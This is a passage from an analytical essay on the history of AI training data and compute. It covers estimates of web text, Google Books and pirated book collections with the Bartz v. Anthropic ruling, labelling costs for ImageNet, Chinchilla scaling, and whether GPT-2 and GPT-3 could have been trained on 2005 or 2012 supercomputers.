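About three quarters of the 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) tokens in the paper come from counting the same text more than once, so only about 100 trillion are distinct.

Estimating how much text existed in earlier years requires a growth rate, and the evidence conflicts. Google's index showed no clear growth over a decade, although the number of internet users kept rising. Old pages may have disappeared as fast as new ones arrived, since studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year. Google may also have limited its index to save money. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a growth rate of 0% to 10% a year for total text. The last column below uses their separate model of internet use, which assumes that every user writes the same amount each year and that nothing is deleted. Under those assumptions, 69% of the 2024 stock was written before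 2020 and 20% before 2010.

| Year | No growth | 10% growth a year | In line with internet use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 400 trillion | 400 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 2020 | 400 trillion | 270 trillion | 280 trillion |
| 2010 | 400 trillion | 105 trillion | 80 trillion |

The lower figures for 2010 are more believable. An earlier team that used the same search method found tens of billions of pages between 2006 and 2015. With 50 billion pages and the average page length of 2013, the adjusted stock would be about 60 trillion tokens. Removing repeated text leaves about 15 trillion tokens of good text, 50 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on in 2020. The fivefold uncertainty in the number of pages also applies to this estimate, but even a fifth of 15 trillion tokens would have been ten times what GPT-3 used.

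Private text could add more. The same paper estimates that all the text users have uploaded, including posts that search engines cannot see, comes to about 3,100 trillion tokens, with perhaps 100 trillion on Facebook alone. Training on the private text would violate users' privacy, and the text belongs to many rival companies.

### Google Books

Books are longer and better edited than most web pages, but someone had to scan them first. According to Google, the University of Michigan expected in 2002 that scanning the 7 million volumes in its library would take 1,000 years, and Google's co-founder Larry Page offered to help do it in six. The company announced agreements with several large libraries in 2004. It had scanned more than 20 million books when Judge Denny Chin issued a court ruling in 2013, and it offered more than 40 million by 2019, according to *15 years of Google Books* (Lee,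 2019).

Digitisation was fastest in the early years. The University of California joined in 2006 and reached 3 million digitised volumes in 2010, but took until 2020 to reach 4.5 million, according to California Digital Library's *4.5 Million UC Volumes Digitized & UC's Most Popular Full View Books* (2020).

Google has not published what it spent. In 2017 *The Atlantic* put the cost at an estimated $400 million for about 25 million books, or $16 each. The non-profit Internet Archive scanned books for about 10 cents a page, or $30 for a 300-page book. At 140,000 tokens per book, 40 million books would contain 5.6 trillion tokens, but many of the books are duplicates. HathiTrust, the shared digital library of Google's partner universities, had 15.7 million volumes in 2017 but only about 8 million different items, 95% of them from Google's scans (EdSurge's *What Happened to Google's Effort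 to Scan Millions of University Library Books?* (2017)). If Google's whole collection has the same proportion of duplicates, it holds nearly 3 trillion tokens of distinct text.

Authors sued in 2005 because Google had copied their books without permission or payment. US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", which courts judge by the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was taken and the effect on the market for the original. Judge Chin ruled for Google in 2013, and an appeals court agreed in 2015 that scanning the books, making them searchable and showing short extracts were all fair uses (Stanford's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015)). The Authors Guild asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the appeals court had let the question of whether Google's use was new and different override the factors written in the law. The Supreme Court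 declined in 2016.

Google's victory did not make the books available to other developers. Each library could download copies only of the books it had supplied, according to Banner Witcoff's *Google Books Affirmed as Fair Use*, so only Google had the full set. The ruling covered search and short extracts, and would not have protected Google if it had handed out whole books still under copyright. The authors had also warned that hackers might steal the files. EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Google, explained that the court dismissed this partly because Google guarded the files so closely. HathiTrust lets scholars run statistical analyses on the collection, but does not let them download the copyrighted text.

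### Pirated books

Developers outside Google took books from pirate libraries. In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser released Books3, a set of 196,640 books taken from a file-sharing site, and the research group EleutherAI included it in the Pile, a free training corpus. Books3 contains about 108 gigabytes of text, or about 27 billion tokens. Library Genesis, a much larger pirate library, offered millions of books and papers.

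The best evidence of how a company used these collections comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors. Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, downloaded Books3 in early 2021, knowing that it consisted of unauthorised copies. In June 2021 Mann downloaded at least 5 million more books from Library Genesis, and in 2022 the company took at least 2 million from another pirate site. At the average length in Books3, the 5 million books, which include duplicates, would contain 700 billion tokens, more than twice what GPT-3 was trained on. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had acquired a library about an eighth the size of Google's at almost no cost.

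Alsup ruled that training language models on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. Scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, which it began to do on a large scale in 2024, was also fair use, but downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

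Other developers were less open about their sources. OpenAI listed two collections called Books1 and Books2 among GPT-3's training data but did not say where they came from.

### What the text cost

Most text was a by-product of other activity, so once it was online, letting another person or machine read it cost almost nothing. The table compares the cost per token of different ways of getting text.

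| Source of text | Basis for the cost | Tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | $4.2 million in donations, 130 trillion distinct tokens | 31 million |
| Google Books | $16 to scan a book | 9,000 |
| New text from paid writers | $10 an hour at 40 words a minute | 300 |
| Books in the Anthropic settlement | $3,000 a book | 47 |

The first figure excludes Amazon's free storage and the developers' own filtering work, so the true cost was higher, but the gap is too wide for this to matter. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would take a year to write 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Common Crawl collected a similar amount for the price of one or two training runs the size of GPT-3's.

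The supply of a by-product does not respond to its buyers' demand. NVIDIA could order more wafers when sales rose, but OpenAI's demand for text did not lead people to write more forum posts. When website owners noticed the demand, some blocked crawlers, which reduced the supply.

The settlement figure is compensation for piracy, not a market price for training rights, but it shows how large the postponed legal risk was. At $3,000 each, the books in Books3 would have cost $590 million, more than 100 times the highest estimate for GPT-3's final training run. If a laboratory had expected in 2020 to pay that much, it would have left the books out, bought and scanned its own copies, or negotiated with publishers for much less.

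### The dispute over payment

Authors and publishers object that developers copied entire works, for profit, without asking. Their stronger argument is that this harms the market for their work. A language model can produce text that competes with a novel, whereas a search engine that shows a few lines of the novel may lead a reader to buy it. The New York Times made a similar complaint when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, based partly on the large amount of its journalism in Common Crawl. Publishers also say that free copying destroys a market in licences that would otherwise exist.

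Developers reply that a model learns patterns from the text and does not sell copies of it, much as Google used whole books to build an index. They add that nobody could negotiate with the often anonymous owners of billions of web pages. Even at one cent per page, licensing a single crawl of 3 billion pages would have cost $30 million, not including the cost of finding the owners.

The second reply is convincing for forum posts and personal websites but weak for books and newspapers, which have known owners who already sell rights. Anthropic's later purchases show that a developer willing to pay could get millions of books legally. US judges have disagreed about the first reply. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in favour of Meta, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He wrote that training on copyrighted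 books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model could flood the market with competing works. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing writers.

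## Did training data run short before 2022?

Labelled images were scarce for most of the 2010s, because someone had to pay people to check each label. English text was plentiful. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on less than 0.5% of the good text on the public web and left unused more than half of the text it had collected. Smaller languages had far less text, and even in English, developers did not yet know how to pick out the most useful pages.

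### ImageNet: millions of labels checked by hand

AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs, each labeled with the object it showed. They came from ImageNet, a collection that the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li started at Princeton University in 2007. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) reports that Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and wanted about a thousand pictures of each kind of object. Few colleagues saw the value of the project. "Prestige comes from building models," said Olga Russakovsky, who later worked on it. Li has said that she won none of the federal grants she applied for to fund ImageNet.

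Search engines supplied pictures for nothing, but most were wrong. Across 1,180 categories of mammals, an average of only 26% of the downloaded pictures showed the right animal, as Li reported in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (2010). The figure was 80% for bottlenose dolphins and 4% for walruses. People therefore had to check every picture, and Li estimated how long that would take:

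40,000 categories × 10,000 pictures × 3 checks / 2 checks per second = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

That is 19 years of work for one person who never slept, or 83 years of ordinary working days. Li's team first tried Princeton undergraduates, who were too slow. They then considered having software do part of the work, but decided that the resulting dataset could be no better than the software. In summer 2008 the team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world did small tasks for small payments. ImageNet grew from nothing in July 2008 to 3 million images that December and 11 million by April 2010. Li and Deng (2017) reported in *Where have we been?* that 49,000 people in 167 countries did the work. The finished dataset had 14.2 million images in about 22,000 categories.

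In *Neglected Free Lunch*, Han, Choe and colleagues (2023) repeated the labeling of the 1.28 million training images from the ImageNet contest. They mixed these with three times as many new pictures and paid Mechanical Turk workers to pick out the correct ones. Having one person look at each picture cost $24,000. Using ten people per picture, as in the original procedure, would have cost $240,000, or 19 cents for each training image. At these rates, labeling all 14.2 million ImageNet images would have cost $270,000 with one person per picture and $2.7 million with ten.

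Even the $240,000 is 240 times the price of AlexNet's two gaming cards. Krizhevsky and colleagues paid none of it, because Li's team gave ImageNet away, but anyone who needed different labels had to pay a similar amount. More detailed labels cost more. Han and colleagues also repeated the labelling of COCO, a set of cluttered everyday scenes in which workers mark every kind of object they see. Using one worker per image cost 12 cents an image, six times the ImageNet rate, and the workers found only 62% of what was there.

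### 300 million images with automatic labels

In the five years after AlexNet, chips got faster and networks got deeper, but most researchers still trained on the same million images. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, tested the effect of training on more than 200 times as many. They used JFT-300M, a Google collection labeled by software that used the text and links around each picture and users' responses to it. The software started with over a billion pairs of images and labels, and kept 375 million labels for 300 million images. About 20% of those labels were wrong. For example, a picture of tortoiseshell glasses might be labeled "tortoise".

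The team trained a 101-layer network on the full collection and on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. It then trained each version further on smaller, hand-labelled datasets for other tasks, such as finding the objects in a scene, and measured the results. Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of images:

score ≈ a + b × log(number of images)

Under this rule, every tripling of the dataset adds the same number of points. Going from 100 to 300 million images helped about as much as going from 10 to 30 million, though it took ten times as many extra images. Compared with training on ImageNet alone, the full collection raised the score for finding objects in COCO from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100 and accuracy on ImageNet itself from 77.5% to 79.2%.

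These gains are modest, but Sun and colleagues think they understate the value of the data. Training took two months on 50 K80 GPUs, and the team stopped after four passes through the images instead of the ten it had planned. Larger networks also gained more. On COCO, a 152-layer network gained about 3 points, compared with 1.9 for a 50-layer network. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that the same logarithmic pattern appeared when other researchers used Instagram photos with hashtags as labels. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) describes a Google collection of nearly 3 billion images with partly automatic labels.

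Automatic labels saved a lot of money. At the rates Han and colleagues paid, checking 300 million images by hand would have cost $5.6 million with one check per image and $56 million with ten. By comparison, renting 50 K80 GPUs for two months at Amazon's 2016 price would have cost about $130,000.

Datasets stayed small because labels were expensive, but also because of limited computing power and habit. Sun and colleagues blamed the long standstill mainly on the lack of any hand-checked collection larger than ImageNet. Yet Li and Deng pointed out in 2017 that most work still relied on only 1 million of ImageNet's images. A set of 100 million Flickr photos was also available, but one team that trained on it saw little further gain, perhaps because its networks were too small.

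### Why text needs no labels

A language model learns by guessing the next word, and the text already contains the answer, so nobody has to label it. The sentence "The dog chased the ball" gives four exercises, starting with "dog" after "The" and "chased" after "The dog". GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens came with about 300 billion free labels. At the rate of about half a cent that Han and colleagues paid for each look at a picture, that many labels would have cost about $1.4 billion.

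Researchers used this trick long before they had large neural networks. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, built a model at Google that simply counted sequences of words. Brants, Dean and colleagues (2008) explain the method in a patent application of the same name. The probability that word y follows word x is:

P(y | x) = count(xy) / count(x)

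If "red" occurs 1,000 times in the corpus and "red wheelbarrow" five times, the probability of "wheelbarrow" after "red" is 0.5%. The model also counts longer sequences. If a sequence never occurs in the corpus, the model drops the first word, looks up the shorter sequence and lowers the score. Google used the scores to choose the most natural wording among possible translations.

Counting word sequences takes very little arithmetic per word, so Google could process up to 2 trillion tokens in 2007, almost seven times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Academics later built an English model from 975 billion tokens of free data (Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen, 2014, *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*), and a run on 535 billion tokens took 8.2 days on one machine. Training a neural network with only a billion parameters on Google's 2 trillion tokens would have taken 1.2 ×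 10²² FLOP, about 25,000 times as much as training AlexNet.

### The text that developers used

Researchers who built more complicated language models therefore chose much smaller collections. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) refers to a "world of abundant data" but sets the benchmark's size at a billion words so that any researcher could test a new method on it. The training portion has about 0.8 billion tokens, according to *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014).

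| Year | Collection | Contents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Google's translation model | Mostly web pages | Up to 2 trillion |
| 2013 | One Billion Word Benchmark | News | 0.8 billion |
| 2014 | Buck and colleagues, English | Common Crawl, 2012–13 | 975 billion |
| 2015 | BookCorpus | About 11,000 self-published books | 1.3 billion |
| 2019 | WebText, for GPT-2 | 40 GB of pages linked from Reddit | 10 billion |
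| 2019 | C4, for Google's T5 | 750 GB from one month of Common Crawl | 190 billion |
| 2020 | GPT-3's collection | Web pages, books, Wikipedia | 499 billion |
| 2020 | The Pile | 22 sources, including papers, code and patents | 220 billion |
| 2021 | MassiveText, for Gopher | 10.5 TB of web pages, books, news and code | 2.35 trillion |

The figures for WebText, C4 and the Pile assume four bytes per token, and the BookCorpus figure assumes three quarters of a word per token. The two collections for counting models, from 2007 and 2014, are far larger than any that developers used for neural networks until 2020. Google and the academics had shown that a trillion tokens could be collected, but nobody could yet afford to train a large neural network on that much text.

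Developers did not use every source equally. For GPT-3, OpenAI set how often each source appeared during training:

| Source | Tokens collected | Share of training | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

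(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. For the Reddit pages, the share implies 3.5 passes rather than OpenAI's 2.9.)

Text that developers thought especially good was in short supply before 2022, but they had plenty of other text. OpenAI considered Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit better than ordinary web text, so it repeated them about three times when training GPT-3 while leaving more than half of its filtered web pages unused. DeepMind left an even larger share of its data unused, training Gopher on 300 billion tokens, about an eighth of its MassiveText dataset.

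### GPT-3's share of the available text

GPT-3's 300 billion tokens were 0.075% of the 400 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues later estimated:

(3 × 10¹¹) / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 0.00075

The 400 trillion figure is for 2024. If the stock was 270 to 280 trillion tokens in 2020, GPT-3's share was 0.11%. Both totals count good text several times, so the fairest comparison is with the distinct tokens of good text in 2020. There were 70 to 100 trillion of these, and OpenAI used 0.3% to 0.4% of them.

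Datasets were growing faster than the web. In a sample of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, Villalobos and colleagues found that the typical training set grew 2.4-fold a year. They expect developers to use up the public stock of text between 2026 and 2032 if this growth continues, so before 2022 the limit was still several years away.

### Chinchilla: the same compute, more text

Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times as large but using only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and most of the largest models of 2020 and 2021 were trained on around 300 billion tokens, whatever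 their size.

DeepMind tested the advice by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the results to find the best balance in three ways:

- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. Small models had too few parameters and large ones saw too little text, so the error was lowest somewhere in between.
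- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest error at each level of compute.
- They fitted a formula to all the results, error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other two terms are the costs of a finite model and a finite corpus.

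In all three cases, the best model size and the best amount of training text grew at almost the same rate. Model size grew as compute to the power of 0.46 to 0.50, and text as compute to the power of 0.50 to 0.54. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use roughly three times as many parameters and three times as much text. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for text.

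The disagreement came partly from how Kaplan's team scheduled training. Developers gradually reduce the size of each adjustment to a model's parameters, so that the model settles by the planned end of the run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and took some measurements partway through, when the adjustments were still large. Those models had higher errors than models whose training was planned to end at that point, which distorted the comparison between the effects of model size and the amount of text. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, too small to reveal a slight curve in the trend.

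DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the subjects and did worse on four.

The ratio makes it possible to calculate how much text earlier models should have had. If tokens = 20 × parameters, then:

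best number of tokens = √(20 × compute / 6)

| Model | Parameters | Tokens used | Tokens per parameter | Best tokens for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 0.7 trillion |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.0 trillion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 1.3 trillion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 1.7 trillion |

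Models like GPT-3 needed three to six times as much text and correspondingly fewer parameters. A version of GPT-3 with 51 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, would have cost OpenAI the same to train and probably worked better.

Hoffmann and colleagues could compare only one pair of models at full scale, but the ratio has held up on other data. They also found on C4 and on computer code that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, and *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that 20 tokens per parameter is close to the best ratio on the Pile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for a fixed training budget. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers with many users later trained on far more tokens per parameter. Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times Chinchilla's amount,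 according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

Earlier models were trained on too little text because developers underestimated its value. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens from MassiveText, the collection it had used for Gopher, which was less than one full pass through the collection. To reach a trillion tokens, OpenAI would have had to double its collection or use all of it twice. Doubling it would have been easy because OpenAI had kept only a small part of the Common Crawl text it started with. By the same formula, a developer would have needed all 70 to 100 trillion tokens of good text only if it had 5,000 to 10,000 times GPT-3's compute.

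### How much did the quality of text matter?

Even when text was abundant, poor choices about which text to train on could have held AI back. In 2026, researchers tested this by training small models with combinations of seven recipes (network designs and training settings) and seven public corpora, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

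With 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one improved scores as much as using 12 times more compute. Switching recipes improved them only as much as using 3.7 times more compute. At this scale, training on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 corpus already had 9 billion, so the gain came from better text rather than more of it. If hardware price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, it takes nine years to improve 12-fold.

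Only three of the seven years fall before 2022. Better text brought an average gain of 1.51-fold a year, or about 2.3-fold between 2019 and 2021 if that rate held. That may be too high, because the Pile did much worse than the 2019 corpus, a public copy of WebText. This is partly because the tests use ordinary English, so the Pile's patents, code and court opinions do little to improve its results. Still, the experiments do not show that developers got much better at choosing text before 2022.

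Later corpora suggest how much usable text earlier developers were missing. Most are selections from Common Crawl, and much of that text was already online in 2020, but developers changed how they filtered it. OpenAI had relied on Reddit users' votes to find good pages for GPT-2, while later teams trained software to predict which pages would improve a model. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 project that filtered 5 trillion tokens of web text and got better results than with hand-picked collections. In another project, models did best when trained on a tenth of the original web data.

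The 12-fold figure probably exaggerates the loss for the largest models. GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in these experiments. The researchers suspect that poor text harms large models less because they have enough capacity to learn from it anyway. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it many times, with smaller gains each time. Better filters were partly a product of cheaper compute, since testing a filter requires training models on the text it keeps.

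### Who had access to the data?

Some of the best data belonged to a few companies. Google kept the JFT-300M images internal, so other researchers could not repeat Sun and colleagues' experiments on them. In 2006, Google published counts of word sequences from a trillion tokens of web text, but it left out sequences that appeared fewer than 40 times. Buck and colleagues explain that this made the counts unsuitable for the most successful type of language model based on such counts. Google shared a version without duplicates with a few researchers but never released it to the public. Microsoft let outsiders query its own model over the internet, but one early translation experiment sent so many queries that the service went down several times.

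Common Crawl removed much of the disadvantage that universities and small companies faced in getting text, although universities still had to clean the pages. Buck and colleagues removed about 80% of their English text as duplicate lines, including "Add to", which appeared 1.4 billion times. Restricted access to data slowed universities and small companies, especially in work on images, but had little effect on the developers of the largest models.

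### Languages with less text

Text in languages other than English could run out much sooner. The table shows how much text Buck and colleagues had in four languages after removing duplicates, and the largest training run each amount could support at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Language | Tokens | Largest run (FLOP) | Model with similar compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 976 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020) |
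| Spanish | 62 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | GPT-2 (2019) |
| Russian | 21 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | BERT-Large (2018) |
| Czech | 5.8 billion | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | Transformer (2017) |

The optimal amount of training compute rises with the square of the number of tokens, so languages differ much more in the compute they can support than in the amount of text they have. English had 16 times as much text as Spanish and could support a training run about 250 times as large. A developer training a purely Czech model would have run short of text in this collection at roughly the compute Google used for the original Transformer.

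These limits could be raised. The 2013 crawls had unusually little text in other languages (English made up 80% of the text, compared with 55% in 2012), and later crawls added much more. Repeating the text a few times would also have helped. But a language with a hundredth as much text as English would still have reached its limit with about a ten-thousandth of the compute, unless its speakers used a model trained mostly on other languages.

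## Could large language models have been built earlier?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Dividing each model's training compute by machine speed suggests that the fastest supercomputer of 2005 could have trained GPT-2 in about four months, and the fastest of 2012 could have trained GPT-3 in a year and a half. Both estimates assume that the team already had the finished designs. Without them, a team in 2005 would almost certainly have failed, and a team in 2012 could at best have matched GPT-2. Once Google published the Transformer in 2017, a rich company had everything it needed to build a very large language model except good evidence that it would be worth the money.

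### Four explanations for the delay

In MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026), Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson argue that inefficient hardware held AI back for about 70 years. Many of the basic ideas were old. Claude Shannon predicted English text from statistics in 1948, Frank Rosenblatt invented an artificial neuron in 1957, and Jeffrey Elman proposed predicting the next word with a neural network in 1990. Brown and Fogelson think the remaining ideas would have come sooner with better computers, because impressive results attract researchers and money. The training text also depended on hardware, since people could fill the web with writing only once they had cheap computers at home.

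The blogger Dynomight attributes the delay to uncertainty. The Romans never explored the Atlantic because they had no reason to expect anything there. If they had found a chest of gold labelled as coming from an island in mid-ocean, they might well have learned to build the ships. When the United States decided in 1961 to land on the moon, engineers already understood the physics and could plan how to do it. But in 2000, nobody knew how to make language models much better, what it would cost or how good the result would be. In Dynomight's account, cheap computation mattered because it started a cycle in which more people could run experiments, promising results attracted researchers and money, and the money paid for larger experiments.

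Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), thinks Google and DeepMind had the hardware, staff and budgets to build GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but did not believe in the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple neural networks become steadily more capable as they get larger and train on more data. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers and a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that "the ideas were all there" and that researchers had lacked data, computing power and finally conviction. Andy Jones, in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020), concluded that the world was in a hardware overhang, meaning that existing hardware could support far larger AI systems than anyone had built.

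Dynomight and Gwern both think too few people expected large models to work. Dynomight thinks the sceptics had good reasons before about 2018, but Gwern calls them "hidebound".

Researchers may also have lacked the methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) make it possible to test this because they measure how much computation better methods saved. Neither claims that methods were the only obstacle. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to larger training runs and 5% to 40% to better methods.

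### Falling costs from ENIAC to the present

Brown and Fogelson estimate the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the training compute of a leading model in 2026, on hardware from three periods. On ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1946, it would have cost about $9 billion trillion in today's money, or 70 million times the world's current annual output. On Titan, the American supercomputer completed in 2012, it would have cost $12 billion, and on rented GPUs in 2026 it costs $105 million.

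These inputs imply that the cost fell about 720 billion-fold from ENIAC to Titan, but the paper gives 719 trillion. The error affects two later comparisons. The paper states that efficiency rose more than 6 trillion times as much before 2012 as after it, but the correct figure is about 6 billion. It also states that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment before 2012, but the correct figure is only 1.7.

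There is a second problem with that comparison. The authors assume that investment grew 1.5-fold a year before 2012 and 4.3-fold a year after. Those are close to the rates that Sevilla and colleagues found for training compute, which grows when hardware improves even if nobody spends more. To find the growth in spending, one has to divide the growth in training compute by the fall in cost:

| Period | Growth in training compute | Fall in the cost of computation | Implied growth in spending |
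|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2012 | 420 billion-fold | 720 billion-fold | None |
| 2012–2026 | 740 million-fold | 114-fold | 6.5 million-fold |

With both corrections, the figures support the paper's main claim about the period before 2012 better than its own comparison does. Hardware explains all the growth before 2012 and very little of it afterwards. The second row also fits the cost of AlexNet, which used up about $7.50 worth of graphics cards. Multiplying that amount by 6.5 million gives $49 million, about half of the paper's $105 million figure for a current model.

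A 2026 model would have cost $12 billion in 2012, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 are much less demanding targets and might have been affordable.

### GPT-2 on the fastest computer of 2005

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and was the first language model to impress many people outside the field. OpenAI did not publish GPT-2's training compute. Dynomight compares four estimates, ranging from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and settles on 10²¹. Epoch AI estimates about twice that.

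BlueGene/L, which IBM built for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the fastest computer in the world from late 2004 to mid-2008. Dynomight divides GPT-2's compute by its speed in November 2005:

10²¹ / (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds ≈ 41 days

According to TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), a ranking of supercomputers, BlueGene/L reached 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on Linpack, a standard test that solves a large set of equations. At the machine's theoretical peak of 3.67 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, GPT-2 would have taken 32 days to train, but neither speed is realistic for training. Two scientific programs ran on the machine at about 27% and 56% of peak, so 25% is a cautious assumption for a well-written training program. Training would have taken 126 days at a quarter of peak, or 165 days at a quarter of the Linpack speed.

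Dynomight also gives $290 million as the price of BlueGene/L. LLNL's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002) shows that this paid for two supercomputers, BlueGene/L and Purple. Even if BlueGene/L had cost all of it and lasted only five years, 126 days of use would have cost $20 million. OpenAI's own GPT-2 run cost about $43,000 at 2019 rental prices, according to the 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. So in 2005 a government, but hardly any research group, could have paid for GPT-2, at up to 500 times the later price.

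Memory limits would have complicated training but not prevented it. BlueGene/L had 32 tebibytes of memory in total, according to TechRadar's *Blue Gene /L retains top supercomputer title*, but it was split among 65,536 small computers, called nodes, with half a gigabyte each. Training with Adam, the usual method of adjusting parameters since the mid-2010s, requires storing four numbers per parameter: the parameter itself, its latest adjustment signal and two running averages. At 8 bytes per number, GPT-2 would have needed 48 gigabytes, so each copy of the model would have taken up about 128 nodes, with some room for intermediate results. The machine could have held 512 copies, each processing a different passage of text.

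The copies would have had to pool their results before every adjustment. With one passage of 1,024 tokens per copy, an adjustment would have come about every 50 seconds, and each node would have exchanged around 94 megabytes with its counterparts in other copies in that time. A supercomputer network could easily handle those few megabytes a second. Traffic among the 128 nodes within each copy would have been much heavier, and programmers would have had to work out how to divide the neural network among them. This was probably feasible, because IBM had designed the machine for problems that need constant communication between nodes.

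A reader of Dynomight's post asked whether there was enough text in 2005. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes, the text of only about 7 million average web pages, and tens of billions of pages were online by the following year. Common Crawl did not exist yet, but a team could have collected that much text in a modest crawl and stored it on disks costing around C$46 at 2004 prices. It would have needed a substitute for Reddit's votes to filter out junk, because OpenAI used pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Reddit was founded only in June 2005.

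### GPT-3 on the fastest computer of 2012

Titan had a peak speed of 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. MIT FutureTech assumes 25% utilisation, which gives:

(3.14 × 10²³) / (0.25 × 2.7 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 46.5 million seconds ≈ 1.5 years

Titan cost $97 million, spread over seven years of use, and drew up to 8,200 kilowatts at about $0.06 per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, training GPT-3 would have used $20 million of machine time and $6 million of electricity, about $27 million in total, or $38 million in today's money. Training GPT-2 would have taken 41 hours and cost $85,000, only about twice what OpenAI paid to train it seven years later.

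Gaming cards offered more arithmetic for the money. At 25% utilisation, one of AlexNet's GTX 580s would have done 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in two years, so training GPT-3 in that time would have taken about 12,500 of them, worth $6.2 million. But nobody had connected gaming cards on that scale. GPT-3's training state alone takes up 2.8 terabytes, at four 4-byte numbers for each of 175 billion parameters, and would have filled the memory of more than 900 cards. The Stanford team that connected 64 cards in 2013 already needed supercomputer networking.

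Gwern goes further and writes that GPT-3 "could have been done decades ago" with the world's computing resources and scientific budgets. This is wrong for any practical purpose, because BlueGene/L would have needed 108 years to train GPT-3 at 25% of its peak speed. The fastest computer of November 2000, which ran at only 4 trillion FLOP/s according to TechRadar, would have needed about 2,500 years even at full speed.

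### How much did better methods save?

All these calculations assume that the earlier team had the Transformer. Before 2017, the leading design for language was the LSTM, a network from the 1990s that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Estimating what a team without the Transformer could have achieved requires knowing how much more computation an LSTM needs than a Transformer to predict text equally well.

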